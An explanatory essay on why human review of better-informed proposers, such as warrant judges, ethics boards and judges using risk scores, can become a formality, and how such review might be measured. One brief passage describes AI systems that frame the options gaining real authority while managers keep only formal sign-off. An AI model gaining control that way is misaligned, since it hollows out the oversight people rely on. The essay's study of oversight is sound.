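# How human review becomes a formality when the reviewed know more

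## How a right to refuse can become a formality

In many decisions, one party proposes what to do and another, who often knows less about the case, can approve or refuse. Ethics boards review research this way, doctors sign off on a machine's reading of a scan, and programmers approve commands before an AI agent runs them. The reviewer is there to stop mistakes and proposals that benefit only the proposer. A common complaint is that these reviews become formalities, in which the reviewer keeps the right to refuse but no longer uses it to any effect.

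Search warrants are an example. Police in Utah normally need a judge's approval to search a home, and the judge must first find probable cause, i.e. good reason to expect evidence of a crime. An officer submits a sworn statement online, and the judge either approves the search or gives a reason for refusing. Judges do this in shifts they informally call "Signing Week", when they also handle arrest warrants, protective orders and first decisions on bail. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), the largest quantitative study of warrants, analysed over 33,000 Utah applications from mid-2017 to early 2020. Judges eventually approved 98% of the applications that officers did not withdraw, and over 93% at the first attempt. The median review took three minutes, and in one case out of ten the judge opened, reviewed and approved the application within a minute.

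Most of the judges refused at least 4% or 5% of what they saw, and some refused more than 20%. Others approved practically everything, and de Figueiredo and colleagues suspect that review had become a "procedural formality" for these judges. The researchers attribute this mainly to how the job works rather than to bad judging.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. A Utah judge has formal authority over every search in the queue. If the judge signs without reading, the police officer has real authority over that search, because it goes ahead as the officer wrote it. The same split exists in companies, where shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often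 rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

*Rubber-stamping* means approving a proposal without a check that could have changed the decision. A judge who reads a hundred applications closely and approves them all has not rubber-stamped any. *Deference* is broader and means adopting someone else's judgment in place of one's own, whether for good or bad reasons.

Real authority can also pass to whoever prepares the choice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that draw up the options and frame the trade-offs between them. Such a system can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI, treats an approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override or escalate. The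 Utah judges had the power to refuse, but their evidence was mostly what the officer had chosen to write down, and they rarely spoke to the officer before deciding.

### Aghion and Tirole's model

Aghion and Tirole's model shows why even a diligent reviewer might stop checking. A principal, who holds formal authority, and a subordinate face several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. At least one is so bad that neither would pick a project at random. The principal's favourite project is worth B to the principal, and the subordinate's favourite is worth αB to the principal on average, where α lies between 0 and 1. A high α means that the two want much the same thing.

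Both then investigate. The principal learns the facts with probability E, at a personal cost g(E) that rises ever more steeply, and the subordinate learns them with probability e. There are three possible outcomes:

- With probability E the principal knows the facts and picks the best project, whatever the subordinate proposes.
- With probability (1 − E)e only the subordinate knows them. The principal approves the proposal, since αB is better than nothing and a blind choice could be much worse.
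- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e) neither knows, and nothing happens.

The subordinate's real authority is therefore (1 − E)e, although the principal could have refused every time.

How hard should the principal look? Knowing the facts adds (1 − α)B if the subordinate would have made a proposal anyway, and the full B if not. Weighted by e and 1 − e, these come to (1 − αe)B. The principal should investigate up to the point where a little more effort costs as much as it brings in:

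(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

As an illustration, let B = 1 and g = E²/2, so that g′(E) is simply E and the condition reads E = 1 − αe. (Aghion and Tirole themselves assume that the marginal cost of effort becomes infinite as E approaches 1. The simpler curve makes no difference to the direction of the results here.)

| Share α | Subordinate informed (e) | Principal informed (E) | Subordinate's real authority |
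|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the principal and subordinate have closely shared interests, the principal's chance of being informed falls from 0.82 to 0.10 as the subordinate goes from knowing little to knowing everything. When their interests diverge more (α = 0.5), it falls only to 0.5.

On these numbers the principal is right to investigate less as the subordinate improves. The principal's expected payoff, net of effort, rises from about 0.52 to 0.9, but would reach only 0.65 if the principal kept investigating as hard as before. Most of the remaining bad proposals get through, however. In a simple version of the model, where only two projects are worth doing, α is the chance that both parties prefer the same one. When α = 0.9, an informed principal would reject one in ten of an expert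 subordinate's proposals, but the actual principal notices only one in ten of those.

However, the principal's calculation uses only an estimate of α. Suppose the true figure is 0.5 but the principal believes it is 0.9. The principal then relaxes to E = 0.10 and approves the wrong project in 45% of cases, compared with 25% if the principal had known the true figure. A subordinate who wants more freedom can get it by seeming trustworthy, and the approval record will look no different at first.

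Workload has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole let one principal oversee several subordinates, and the burden on the principal depends on the total attention spent. In the illustration above, a principal with eight subordinates who each know little (e = 0.2) can be informed about any one of them with probability 0.10, the same as a principal with a single expert. The best organisation in Aghion and Tirole's model always overloads its principals somewhat, because an overloaded principal cannot meddle, and subordinates who expect no meddling put in more effort. Urgency also weakens review. The sooner a decision loses its value, the more cursory the check, and a principal who trusts the subordinate enough does not check at all. A judge in Signing Week faces both pressures, with many files and little time for each.

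An uninformed principal still has one useful option when one of the possible projects would do real harm and the subordinate can prove which one it is. The principal can refuse to sign anything until the subordinate has ruled that project out. The principal only needs to be able to check the proof, but this approach fails if the subordinate can only offer an assurance.

### When the adviser is a machine

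Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) add an AI to the same model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. An organisation gives an employee an AI that finds the organisation's best project with probability q, at no effort. Even when employees keep the final say, they make less effort as the AI improves, particularly if its choices suit them fairly well. This can leave the organisation worse off. Suppose the cost curve is the same as before and each side's favourite project gives the other 0.9 of the best value. Without an AI, the organisation gets 0.90. With an AI that finds that project four times in five, it gets about 0.83, because the employee looks much less often and the AI does not make up the difference. In this version of the model, an AI is worth having only once q reaches 0.9.

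Some experimental evidence supports this. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. Some had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, some had one that was right about 75% of the time, and some had no AI. The recruiters with the better AI followed it more often, spent less time and effort on each application, and judged less accurately than those with the worse AI. The difference in accuracy was clear on a ten-point scale that took the recruiter's confidence into account, but weaker and less certain on the question of whom to interview. Both groups with an AI did better on average than the group without one. The instructions told the recruiters how accurate their AI was, so the experiment partly tests what people do when they believe their AI is good.

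People can defer to an AI more than accuracy alone would justify, because working out their own answer takes effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work the problem out. A rational person will sometimes accept the AI's answer even when their own would be more likely to be right, because the gain in accuracy is not worth the effort.

All of this differs somewhat from *automation bias*, psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it to be wrong. The principal in Aghion and Tirole's model approves for lack of evidence, like a doctor who signs a report without opening the X-ray image. A doctor who sees a fracture on the image, but still signs a report of no fracture because the software found none, shows automation bias. Both doctors sign a bad report, so we can't distinguish the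 two problems by the outcome alone. But more time or better pay for careful work should help the first doctor, and might do little for the second.

### The arithmetic of overruling

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who has learned the facts is always right. Real reviewers make mistakes even after looking carefully, which changes how useful a refusal is.

Suppose a reviewer answers a two-option question correctly 80% of the time and an adviser does so 90% of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning each is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the other is. In 100 cases, they will both be right in 72 and both wrong in 2. They will disagree in the other 26, and the reviewer will be right in 8 of those, or 31%. If the adviser is right 99% of the time, the reviewer is right in only 4% of disagreements. A reviewer who overruled the adviser at every disagreement would make the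 pair right 80% of the time, the same as the reviewer alone.

A refusal can still be sensible if a wrong approval does enough more harm than a wrong refusal. With an adviser who is right 90% of the time, it must do more than 2.25 times the harm (18 divided by 8). With the 99% adviser, it must do about 25 times the harm. Some decisions easily meet that threshold, such as whether to let software delete a company's only copy of its records. These thresholds hold only if good and bad proposals are equally common. If nine in ten are good, the threshold for the 90% adviser rises from 2.25 to about 20.

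Whether reviewers know when they are likely to be right also matters. Suppose the reviewer's 80% accuracy is an average of 95% on half the cases and 65% on the other half, while the adviser is right 90% of the time on both. If the reviewer overrules the adviser only in the first half, the pair will be right 92.5% of the time, better than either alone. Against a 99% adviser the same policy fails, because even the reviewer's confident objections would be wrong about five times out of six.

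The adviser's and reviewer's errors may not be independent. If the reviewer also goes wrong wherever the adviser does, perhaps because both rely on the same misleading document, they will disagree less often, and the reviewer will be wrong every time they do. If they never go wrong on the same case, the reviewer will be right in a third of disagreements. On a question with two possible answers, the less accurate party cannot be right in most disagreements, whatever the pattern of errors. Overlap has a larger effect on how many of the adviser's mistakes the reviewer notices, since the reviewer would privately disagree with 80% of them if the errors were independent and with none if the overlap were complete.

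In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid people online to judge whether statements were true or false, and scored them against an answer key. Human and AI errors were nearly independent. In the main test, people working alone were right 68.9% of the time, and people who saw the AI's estimate were right 72.3% of the time. The AI alone, an older model (GPT-4o), was right 73.3% of the time. Seeing the AI's estimate also reduced people's effort by 9% to 11%, depending on the measure. But they did worse than the AI mainly because they trusted their own information too much and departed from the AI's estimate too often, which is more or less the opposite of automation bias.

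The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave the rest to people, and it reached 74.9%. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues repeat the calculation for a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming that people would respond to its estimates as they did to the older model's. The AI alone scores 86.4%. People who decide every case with its advice would score 83.0%, so human review of every case would make the results over three percentage points worse. The best split would give people about 14% of cases and score 86.7%, a gain of only 0.3 points over the AI alone.

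All of this assumes a right answer that somebody can check. Without one, "right 80% of the time" and the 31% have no clear meaning. Probable cause is partly a matter of discretion, and two competent judges may differ over the same application. In other cases the reviewer's preference is itself the standard. A client who rejects an architect's drawings is not mistaken about them, however much more the architect knows. The reason to defer is then weaker, because the adviser knows more about how to get something, while the disagreement may be about what to want. But it is also harder to show that a reviewer is doing the job badly.

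### Why a low override rate proves little

The obvious way to find out whether a review is more than a formality is to count refusals. The *override rate*, the share of proposals or recommendations that the reviewer rejects or changes, is easy to collect. In 2015, state and federal authorities in the United States asked for 4,148 wiretaps and judges denied none, as The Washington Times (2016) reported from the courts' annual figures.

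A figure like that could arise because judges sign anything, or because investigators are careful and apply only when they have a case. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley think that both explanations are partly true for Utah. They could not say how much each contributes, because nobody knows what share of the applications deserved approval.

Refusals may also be rare because of a *deterrent effect*, in which proposers bring better proposals because they expect a review. A forum post on organisational culture, *rubber stamp errors*, distinguishes powerless rubber stamps from powerful ones. When the stamp is powerless, the proposer is really in charge. A powerful stamp also almost never refuses, but only because the proposer takes care never to bring anything that would be refused. The two are easy to confuse. A reviewer with a powerful stamp who fears being a mere formality may start refusing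 good proposals to prove otherwise. A reviewer with a powerless stamp may choose proposers carelessly, believing that a later check will catch any problems.

Suppose three reviewers each receive 1,000 proposals and refuse eight, and all eight are bad. The *catch rate* is the share of bad proposals that a reviewer stops.

| Situation | Bad proposals received | Override rate | Catch rate | Bad proposals if the review ended |
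|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 100 | 0.8% | 8% | 100 |
| Good proposals | 10 | 0.8% | 80% | 10 |
| Deterrent effect | 10 | 0.8% | 80% | 100 |

The override rate is the same in all three. We can identify the neglectful reviewer by the catch rate, since that reviewer lets 92 bad proposals through while the others let through two. But the catch rate doesn't show whether proposers are good anyway or good because somebody is looking. To find that out, we have to see what happens when the review changes, e.g. when a stricter reviewer takes over or some kinds of proposal no longer need approval.

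Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates as one measure of real authority, but warn that the count needs correcting for subordinates who hold back their favourite project because they know it would be rejected. They also explain that more checking should deter bad behaviour when everybody knows in advance what a bad proposal is, as with cheating on taxes, but can discourage the search when the subordinate's job is to discover something new. Deterrence also requires a proposer who reacts to the prospect of review. A fixed risk-scoring formula gives the same number whether or not anybody will question it, although the people who build the formula may well care.

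Several Utah police officers told the researchers that they had strong views about which judges to avoid, and that they often held an application back until a more favourable judge came on shift. This makes the judges' individual override rates harder to interpret. If officers save their weaker applications for lenient judges, strict judges will see better applications and refuse fewer of them than they otherwise would, while the lenient judges' near-perfect approval rates will cover weaker applications. Strict judges do deter officers from bringing them bad applications, but some of those applications just go to another judge.

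A superior who rarely refuses may also be following a deliberate policy. They may know the facts and still let a minor matter pass because they have promised to step in only on important ones, so that subordinates keep their initiative. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping.

### Better ways to measure a review

The most direct way to test a reviewer is to plant errors. The tester mixes proposals known to be bad in with real ones and counts how many the reviewer stops. This gives the catch rate, which can rarely be measured from real cases because nobody has a list of the bad proposals that got through. The tester also knows what is wrong with each planted proposal, whereas an ordinary answer key can be mistaken. When Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the key, they found the key wrong or ambiguous in 12.

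Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the test will measure how well the reviewer spots clumsy fakes. Reviewers who know they are being tested will look more closely than usual, and staying alert is harder when real errors are rare. If a reviewer approves a planted proposal, there must be a way to withdraw it before it does any harm. A handful of tests is not enough, because a reviewer who stops eight out of ten planted proposals might have a true catch rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%.

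Time per case is much easier to obtain, and it works best as a lower limit. Nobody can read a long sworn statement properly in under a minute, so a review that short is good evidence of neglect unless the case is very simple. Longer times are harder to interpret. Utah measures the time from when the judge opens the file until the decision, which includes interruptions such as phone calls. A faster review isn't always worse, either. Judges who used to be criminal defence lawyers took over two minutes less than the others on average, after adjusting for other factors, and they may know where the weak points are. Each extra year on the bench was associated with about 13 seconds less, but the timings don't show whether this reflects growing skill or growing indifference.

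Another measure is how often the reviewer was right to refuse. By the arithmetic above, a reviewer with 80% accuracy who objected to a 90% adviser at every disagreement would be right 31% of the time, so a reviewer whose refusals turn out right 60% of the time is choosing them well. A reviewer who refuses often and is seldom right is doing damage. But refusing a proposal often prevents anyone from checking whether the refusal was right. If a judge does not allow a search, nobody learns what it would have found. Utah agencies also seem to have kept the text of refused and withdrawn applications for six months at most, so De Figueiredo and colleagues could read only the approved ones. In a random sample of 231, they found several with very weak grounds, including one that did not explain why police needed DNA from two people after a traffic stop had turned up a stolen gun.

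Finally, a reviewer can have a large influence without ever giving a final refusal, by getting proposals changed before approving them. Final approval rates don't measure this. In Utah, about 10% of applications failed at the first attempt, because the judge refused them or the officer withdrew them, and roughly seven in ten of those were later approved. One application was submitted seventeen times. The judges were doing useful work that the 98% figure leaves out if officers added missing facts or narrowed the search before resubmitting, but not if officers sent the same text to a different judge. The courts would have to keep and compare every version to find out which happened.

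## Research ethics boards and the studies they approve

In the United States, an *institutional review board* (IRB) must approve government-funded research on people and trials of new drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. The board, a committee of at least five people, reviews a study's ethics and safety before it starts. Congress first required these boards in 1974. Two years earlier, the Associated Press had reported that the US Public Health Service was still studying Black men with syphilis at Tuskegee without offering them penicillin, the standard treatment since 1943. The country now has about 2,300 boards, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

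A board can approve a study, refuse it, or require changes before it starts. Under the main federal regulations, known as the Common Rule, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to participants and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the value of the knowledge. It must also find that the researchers will choose participants fairly and tell them enough to give informed consent. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board has formal authority over whether the study goes ahead.

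Researchers usually know far more about a study than the board does. They designed it, they know the disease and the earlier results, and they wrote the documents the board reads. Board members come from varied backgrounds, and at least one must have mainly non-scientific interests. *Flying Blind* (2024), a paper on how boards assess scientific value, cites interviews in which some members admitted to ignoring scientific value and others said they did not feel qualified to judge it. A board can't weigh a study's risks properly without judging its scientific value, because a badly designed trial can expose volunteers to harm without producing any useful knowledge.

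### From submission to approval

A hospital doctor who wants to test a new heart drug sends the board a *protocol*, the detailed plan of the study, along with the consent form and any advertisements for volunteers. An anonymous survey would probably be exempt from review. A study with no more than *minimal risk*, the level of risk in daily life or a routine check-up, might qualify for *expedited review* by one experienced member, who can approve it or ask for changes. Only the full board can refuse it.

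The drug trial has to go to the full board, so a majority of the members must meet, including at least one non-scientist. Many boards ask a few members to read the file beforehand and summarise it for the rest. At some boards, if these readers have no concerns, the others hardly discuss the study. One or two people who are not experts in the field may then in effect make the decision. If the board wants changes, the doctor revises the documents and sends them back. Once the board is satisfied, the doctor can start recruiting.

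The board must then conduct a *continuing review* of the trial at least once a year, though some low-risk studies no longer need one. It must also handle protocol amendments and adverse-event reports, which describe medical problems that participants have had.

Research ethics boards have a lot of work for committees made up mostly of busy volunteers. In 1998, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services warned that boards "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". For the report *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), inspectors gathered information from about 75 boards and visited six large academic medical centres, where the number of new studies to review had risen by 42% on average in five years. A typical meeting there lasted about two and a half hours and had 18 new studies, 9 expedited reviews, 43 amendments and 21 adverse-event reports on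 its agenda.

The members would have had about 100 seconds for each item if they had divided their time equally, or just over eight minutes for each new study if they had spent all of it on those. Members can read files before they meet, so these figures understate the attention a study receives, but members would still have had little time in the meeting to argue about anything difficult.

Continuing review got even less attention. One member told the inspectors that he looked through the yearly summaries during the meeting to see whether a patient had died, and generally asked no questions if nobody had. A board's decision does little if nobody checks whether researchers obey it, and officials at the six centres said they had seldom visited a research site in the past year. In a companion report, the HHS Office of Inspector General cited its earlier findings on trials of four medical devices.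 Researchers had implanted one device in three times as many people as the board had approved, and one project had continued for six weeks after the board suspended it.

The inspectors warned that boards had little capacity to notice problems. They did not audit individual boards, and they said explicitly that they were not claiming widespread abuse. Nearly two years later, the inspector general found that the government had enacted few of the recommended reforms, as CancerNetwork's *Inspector General Office Report Finds Little Progress in IRB System Reform* describes.

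### What board members discuss

Figures on refusals are scarce. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, found that no national system gathered evidence on how review affects research. According to a 2009 congressional hearing, Coast, a commercial board in Colorado, had rejected only one of 356 proposals in five years.

Requests for changes are much more common. Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012), in *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule*, observed and recorded 20 meetings at 10 leading academic medical centres between 2006 and 2009. Members questioned the informed consent arrangements or asked for changes to them in 92 of the 104 reviews (88%).

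Lidz and colleagues also read each application to see which of the Common Rule's other requirements were relevant to the study but not adequately covered. They then checked whether anyone at the meeting raised them.

| Requirement | Reviews in which it needed discussion | Reviews in which nobody discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising risk | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Comparing risks with benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
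| Choosing participants fairly | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Protecting privacy | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Protecting vulnerable participants | 55 | 7 (13%) |

In more than half of the reviews where the application had not adequately compared the risks with the benefits, nobody at the meeting compared them either. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* (2020) points out that a lack of discussion can simply mean that a proposal is routine, but this doesn't explain these results well, because Lidz and colleagues counted only the issues that an application had left open. Some members may have thought about the risks and benefits without mentioning them, or settled the matter before the meeting. But these were leading centres and observers were in the room, so ordinary meetings elsewhere may be less thorough.

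In Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz describes the ethics boards' discussions as thoughtful and serious, but says they sometimes don't cover everything. He suggests that boards could leave consent forms to their staff and spend more time on safety.

### Whether the changes reduce risk

Boards do more than edit consent forms. Members discussed how to minimise risk in 65 of the 82 reviews that called for it. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* (2016), a critique of the system, adds that boards in the same recordings often asked researchers to change the design of the study. But we don't know how many of these requests made a study safer. For example, an extra blood test might reveal liver damage early or only add to the cost.

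A better consent form can also protect people by leading them to turn down a study that would be bad for them. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, describes a 47-year-old man who died in 2002 in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug, after 22 days of fever, a rapid heartbeat and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of these side effects, but the board had failed to ensure that participants heard about them before the trial began.

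A consent form only helps people who understand it. The 1998 inspectors found that very few boards watched researchers obtain consent or asked participants about it afterwards. Boards were putting much of their effort into the form without finding out whether it helped the people who signed it.

### The undercover test of 2009

Kutz led special investigations at GAO, and his team tested boards by inventing a study. They made up a medical device company with a mailbox for an address, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device meant to help women heal after surgery. The device resembled several examples of "significant risk" devices in guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The investigators kept parts of the protocol vague and sent it to three commercial boards.

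Two of the boards asked so many questions that the investigators gave up. One wanted the results of the animal tests that the protocol mentioned. The other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions, and one of its members later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The third board, which ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identifies as Coast, asked for a consent form that a ten-year-old could follow, and then approved the study unanimously. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". Members never saw any animal results, and they had accepted a false statement that the FDA had already cleared the device, which they could have checked in the FDA's online database. In a count of required changes, the study would appear as one the board had improved before approval, although the simpler wording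 did not make the device safer.

A defence of Coast in the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials argued that GAO had deceived the board through fraud. It said that no real sponsor had ever done this to Coast and that no patient in a trial the board reviewed had suffered serious physical harm. Boards are not set up to detect forgery, and none of the three questioned the fake licence. But the other two boards objected to the study without realising the company was fake. Coast could have asked for the animal results too, and an honest company with a dangerous device might have got the same easy approval. Coast later admitted to "vulnerabilities" in its system, stopped taking on new FDA-regulated studies, and eventually closed.

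The test shows that a board can approve a bad protocol, but not how often this happens. Two refusals from three boards are compatible with a true refusal rate between about 9% and 99%. Kutz's team also looked for boards with less burdensome initial paperwork, so the three may not have been typical.

But a sponsor needs only one approval, and the 1998 inspectors found that sponsors did not always tell a board about earlier reviews. If each board stops two thirds of bad protocols and the boards make mistakes independently, a sponsor willing to try three boards will get a bad protocol approved about 70% of the time. The Utah officers who waited for a favourable judge did something similar, but a commercial board, unlike a judge, earns its income from the sponsors whose studies it reviews. Independent boards, which don't belong to an organisation that conducts or sponsors research, reviewed 25%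 of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021.

Kutz's team also invented a board and advertised it with the slogan "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for ongoing trials that involved invasive surgery. HHS registered the fake board and approved the fake device company's *assurance*, a promise to follow the rules, which researchers must give before they can receive federal funding. HHS officials said they did not check whether the information in these applications was true, and that the assurance process was not a meaningful protection against this kind of abuse. Yet people at one of the boards that had objected to the device said the HHS assurance number made the company more credible.

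### The complaint that boards are too strict

Researchers generally accept the case for ethical review but often feel that boards concentrate on unimportant details, according to *The Ethics Police* (2011), a study of how boards see their own power. In *Research on Human Subjects* (2006), the American Association of University Professors objects to reviewing research that poses no serious risk, and calls such review a threat to academic freedom.

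*Frustration with IRB Bureaucracy & Despotism*, a 2011 column in Applied Clinical Trials, describes a case that is almost a test of how boards handle a harmless proposal. Twelve boards reviewed the same brochure, which explained the general risks and benefits of joining a clinical trial without advertising any particular study. All twelve suggested revisions, and one rejected the brochure because it contained the word "hope".

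Stories like this show that boards can be petty, but not how much this burdens research. Silberman and Kahn looked for evidence of such a burden and found it likely only when several local boards review the same study at different sites. The government has since changed its rules. Since 2020, research that HHS supports at more than one institution has generally had to use a single board. The revised rules also exempt more types of low-risk study from review. With a single board, researchers don't have to negotiate a dozen versions of one consent form, but no second board will notice what the first one missed.

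The same board can delay a harmless survey for weeks over its wording and then approve a dangerous device in an afternoon, especially if its members are more confident about language than about surgery. Time spent on the survey also leaves less for the device. Making the board stricter overall would add to the delays without necessarily catching more dangerous studies, while making it more lenient would speed up reviews without improving its judgment of risk.

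### What would settle the argument

Approval rates can't show whether boards are too lax, for the reasons that applied to judges. The rate of required changes can't show this either. If a board asks for consent edits in 88% of safe studies and 88% of dangerous ones, we can't tell from its requests whether it can distinguish the two.

Injury counts may be a poor measure of a board's work, even though they seem more direct. Federal officials considered a central database of adverse events when they revised the Common Rule, but dropped the idea after many people questioned whether the numbers would be valid. Patients in trials are often already ill, and many of their medical problems have nothing to do with the research. Sponsors, hospitals and researchers also protect participants, so a low injury rate may owe little to the board.

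Most studies of research ethics boards have measured something easier than how well the boards protect people. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls and colleagues, 2015) covered about 200 studies. More than half examined how boards are organised and what procedures they follow, and 54 examined how long review takes. Only 26 compared boards' performance with existing standards or legislation. The US Government Accountability Office drew on four systematic reviews for its 2023 report, including one by Abbott and Grady from 2011, and concluded that nobody had a validated measure of how well boards protect people.

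Government inspections don't make up for the weaknesses in board review. The FDA completed 1,599 inspections of boards between 2010 and 2021 and found serious violations in 4% of them. The most common problems in its warning letters were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. The HHS office that oversees research on people completed only 88 inspections in the same period, though its staff also attend a board meeting and read more protocols than FDA inspectors do. In about half of its routine inspections, the office found that the board had broken the rules. Neither agency had assessed whether review keeps participants safe.

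A better test would be to send many boards the same set of mock protocols, some with a known danger and some harmless. For the dangerous ones, the testers would record whether each board found the problem and whether the changes it required would remove it. For the harmless ones, they would count the days of delay and the required changes that brought no benefit. The results would show whether boards are too lax or too obstructive, and many may well be both.

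In 2023, GAO suggested mock protocols and audits in which members of other boards observe meetings. HHS consulted experts in 2023 and 2024 but adopted no new way of measuring effectiveness, and GAO closed its recommendation because the consultation had met its intent. The FDA now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years, and by December 2025 it was also exploring AI tools to help it conduct more inspections. More inspections could reach boards that nobody has inspected for years, but inspectors who mainly look for missing minutes will still learn little about a board's judgment.

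Mock protocols would work best for clear dangers, because experts sometimes disagree about what a board should have noticed. Between 2004 and 2009, doctors at 22 sites tested two oxygen levels for premature babies, both within the accepted range, to find out which better prevented an eye disease that can cause blindness. The lower level reduced the disease, but more of the babies who received it died. In 2013 HHS officials concluded that the lead university's board had approved consent documents that left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including the higher risk of death. They then put enforcement on hold while they worked out how to define "reasonably foreseeable", and were still finalising the guidance in January 2023.

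## American judges and risk scores in bail and sentencing

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The judge may accept a promise to return to court, demand money as security (*bail*), or keep the defendant in jail. In many courts the judge first sees a *risk score*, a statistical estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. In a 2019 survey cited in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023), close to two thirds of US jurisdictions used such a tool. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) counted at least 28 states that used risk scores in sentencing.

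A risk score usually comes with a recommendation, which the judge may reject. Judges have done so often, and in some states most of the time, so their right to refuse was clearly more than a formality. It is much less clear whether their refusals improved the decisions.

### How a score reaches the judge

Researchers build a risk score by searching the records of past defendants for characteristics that went with missed court dates or new arrests. Each characteristic adds or subtracts points, and the total puts a new defendant in a risk category. The Public Safety Assessment, developed with money from the foundation Arnold Ventures, uses nine factors covering age, the current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a warning flag for violent crime. A second formula combines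 these with the county's policies and resources to produce a recommendation.

Associated Press (2019) described a hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a court commissioner decides bail. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them over a fight with his fiancée, and had already missed a court date. The risk assessment tool recommended a *signature bond*, a promise to return with no money up front. After the lawyers argued about bail, the commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the recommendation. According to PBS Wisconsin, the man came to court two months later with no new crimes on his record, but failed to return to court that October, when his sentencing was due.

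*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) recounts that the supreme courts of Indiana (in 2010) and Wisconsin (in 2016) accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges keep discretion over how to use them. That argument would be weak if judges always followed the score.

### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky has had some kind of pretrial algorithm since the 1970s, but judges used it inconsistently. In 2011, after the number of people in its jails and prisons had grown rapidly for a decade, the state made the assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. The new law also made immediate release without money bail the default for anyone with a low or moderate score, though judges could decide otherwise.

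If judges had always followed the default of releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, the share of these defendants released before trial would have risen from 63% to 100%. Stevenson and Doleac found that it rose to 67%, then fell below its starting point within a couple of years. The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without requiring money, overruling the default almost two-thirds of the time. (Other defendants got out by paying.) Some judges followed the default more than 70% of the time, while others almost never did. Comparing the years before and after a law can't rule out that something else pushed releases down, but the high override rates don't depend on that comparison.

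The economist Alex Albright found in 2019 that overrides also differed by race. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to a risk score, Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The reform therefore widened the racial gap in releases.

Albright later measured the effect of the recommendation using a natural experiment in which bail judges received one in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that decisions changed even when the predicted risk stayed the same. Recommendations can have this effect even if judges often override them. For example, if judges would otherwise have been lenient in 30% of such cases, a lenient recommendation would raise that to about 40%, and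 they would still reject most lenient recommendations.

Virginia introduced risk scores in sentencing statewide in 2002, also to relieve crowded jails and prisons. The legislature asked for a tool to identify the 25% of non-violent offenders who posed the lowest risk, so that judges could divert them to probation or another lighter sentence. The tool covered people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud whom the state's guidelines would otherwise have sent to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following every recommendation would have increased diversions by up to 25%. Instead, the diversion rate went from 34% to 33%. The median judge diverted about 40% of the people the tool recommended, and individual judges ranged from around 20% to almost 70%. Some judges may have had few alternatives to prison, but rates were also low in many of the state's most populous counties.

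Virginia's judges did pay some attention to the scores. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) found that people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores received shorter ones. But it found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The version published in 2024 again found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. It also found that judges departed systematically from the recommendations, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing crime.

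*Ghosting the Machine* notes that Virginia's tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high score may agree that the defendant is likely to reoffend but see his youth as a reason for mercy. The law lets sentencing judges weigh several aims, so the short sentence isn't necessarily an error.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

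Bail decisions are easier to assess, because in some places the law allows judges to consider only whether the defendant will misbehave before trial. But to know whether a judge was right to detain somebody, we would have to know what that person would have done if released. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, because the decision we want to evaluate also determines which outcomes we can observe.

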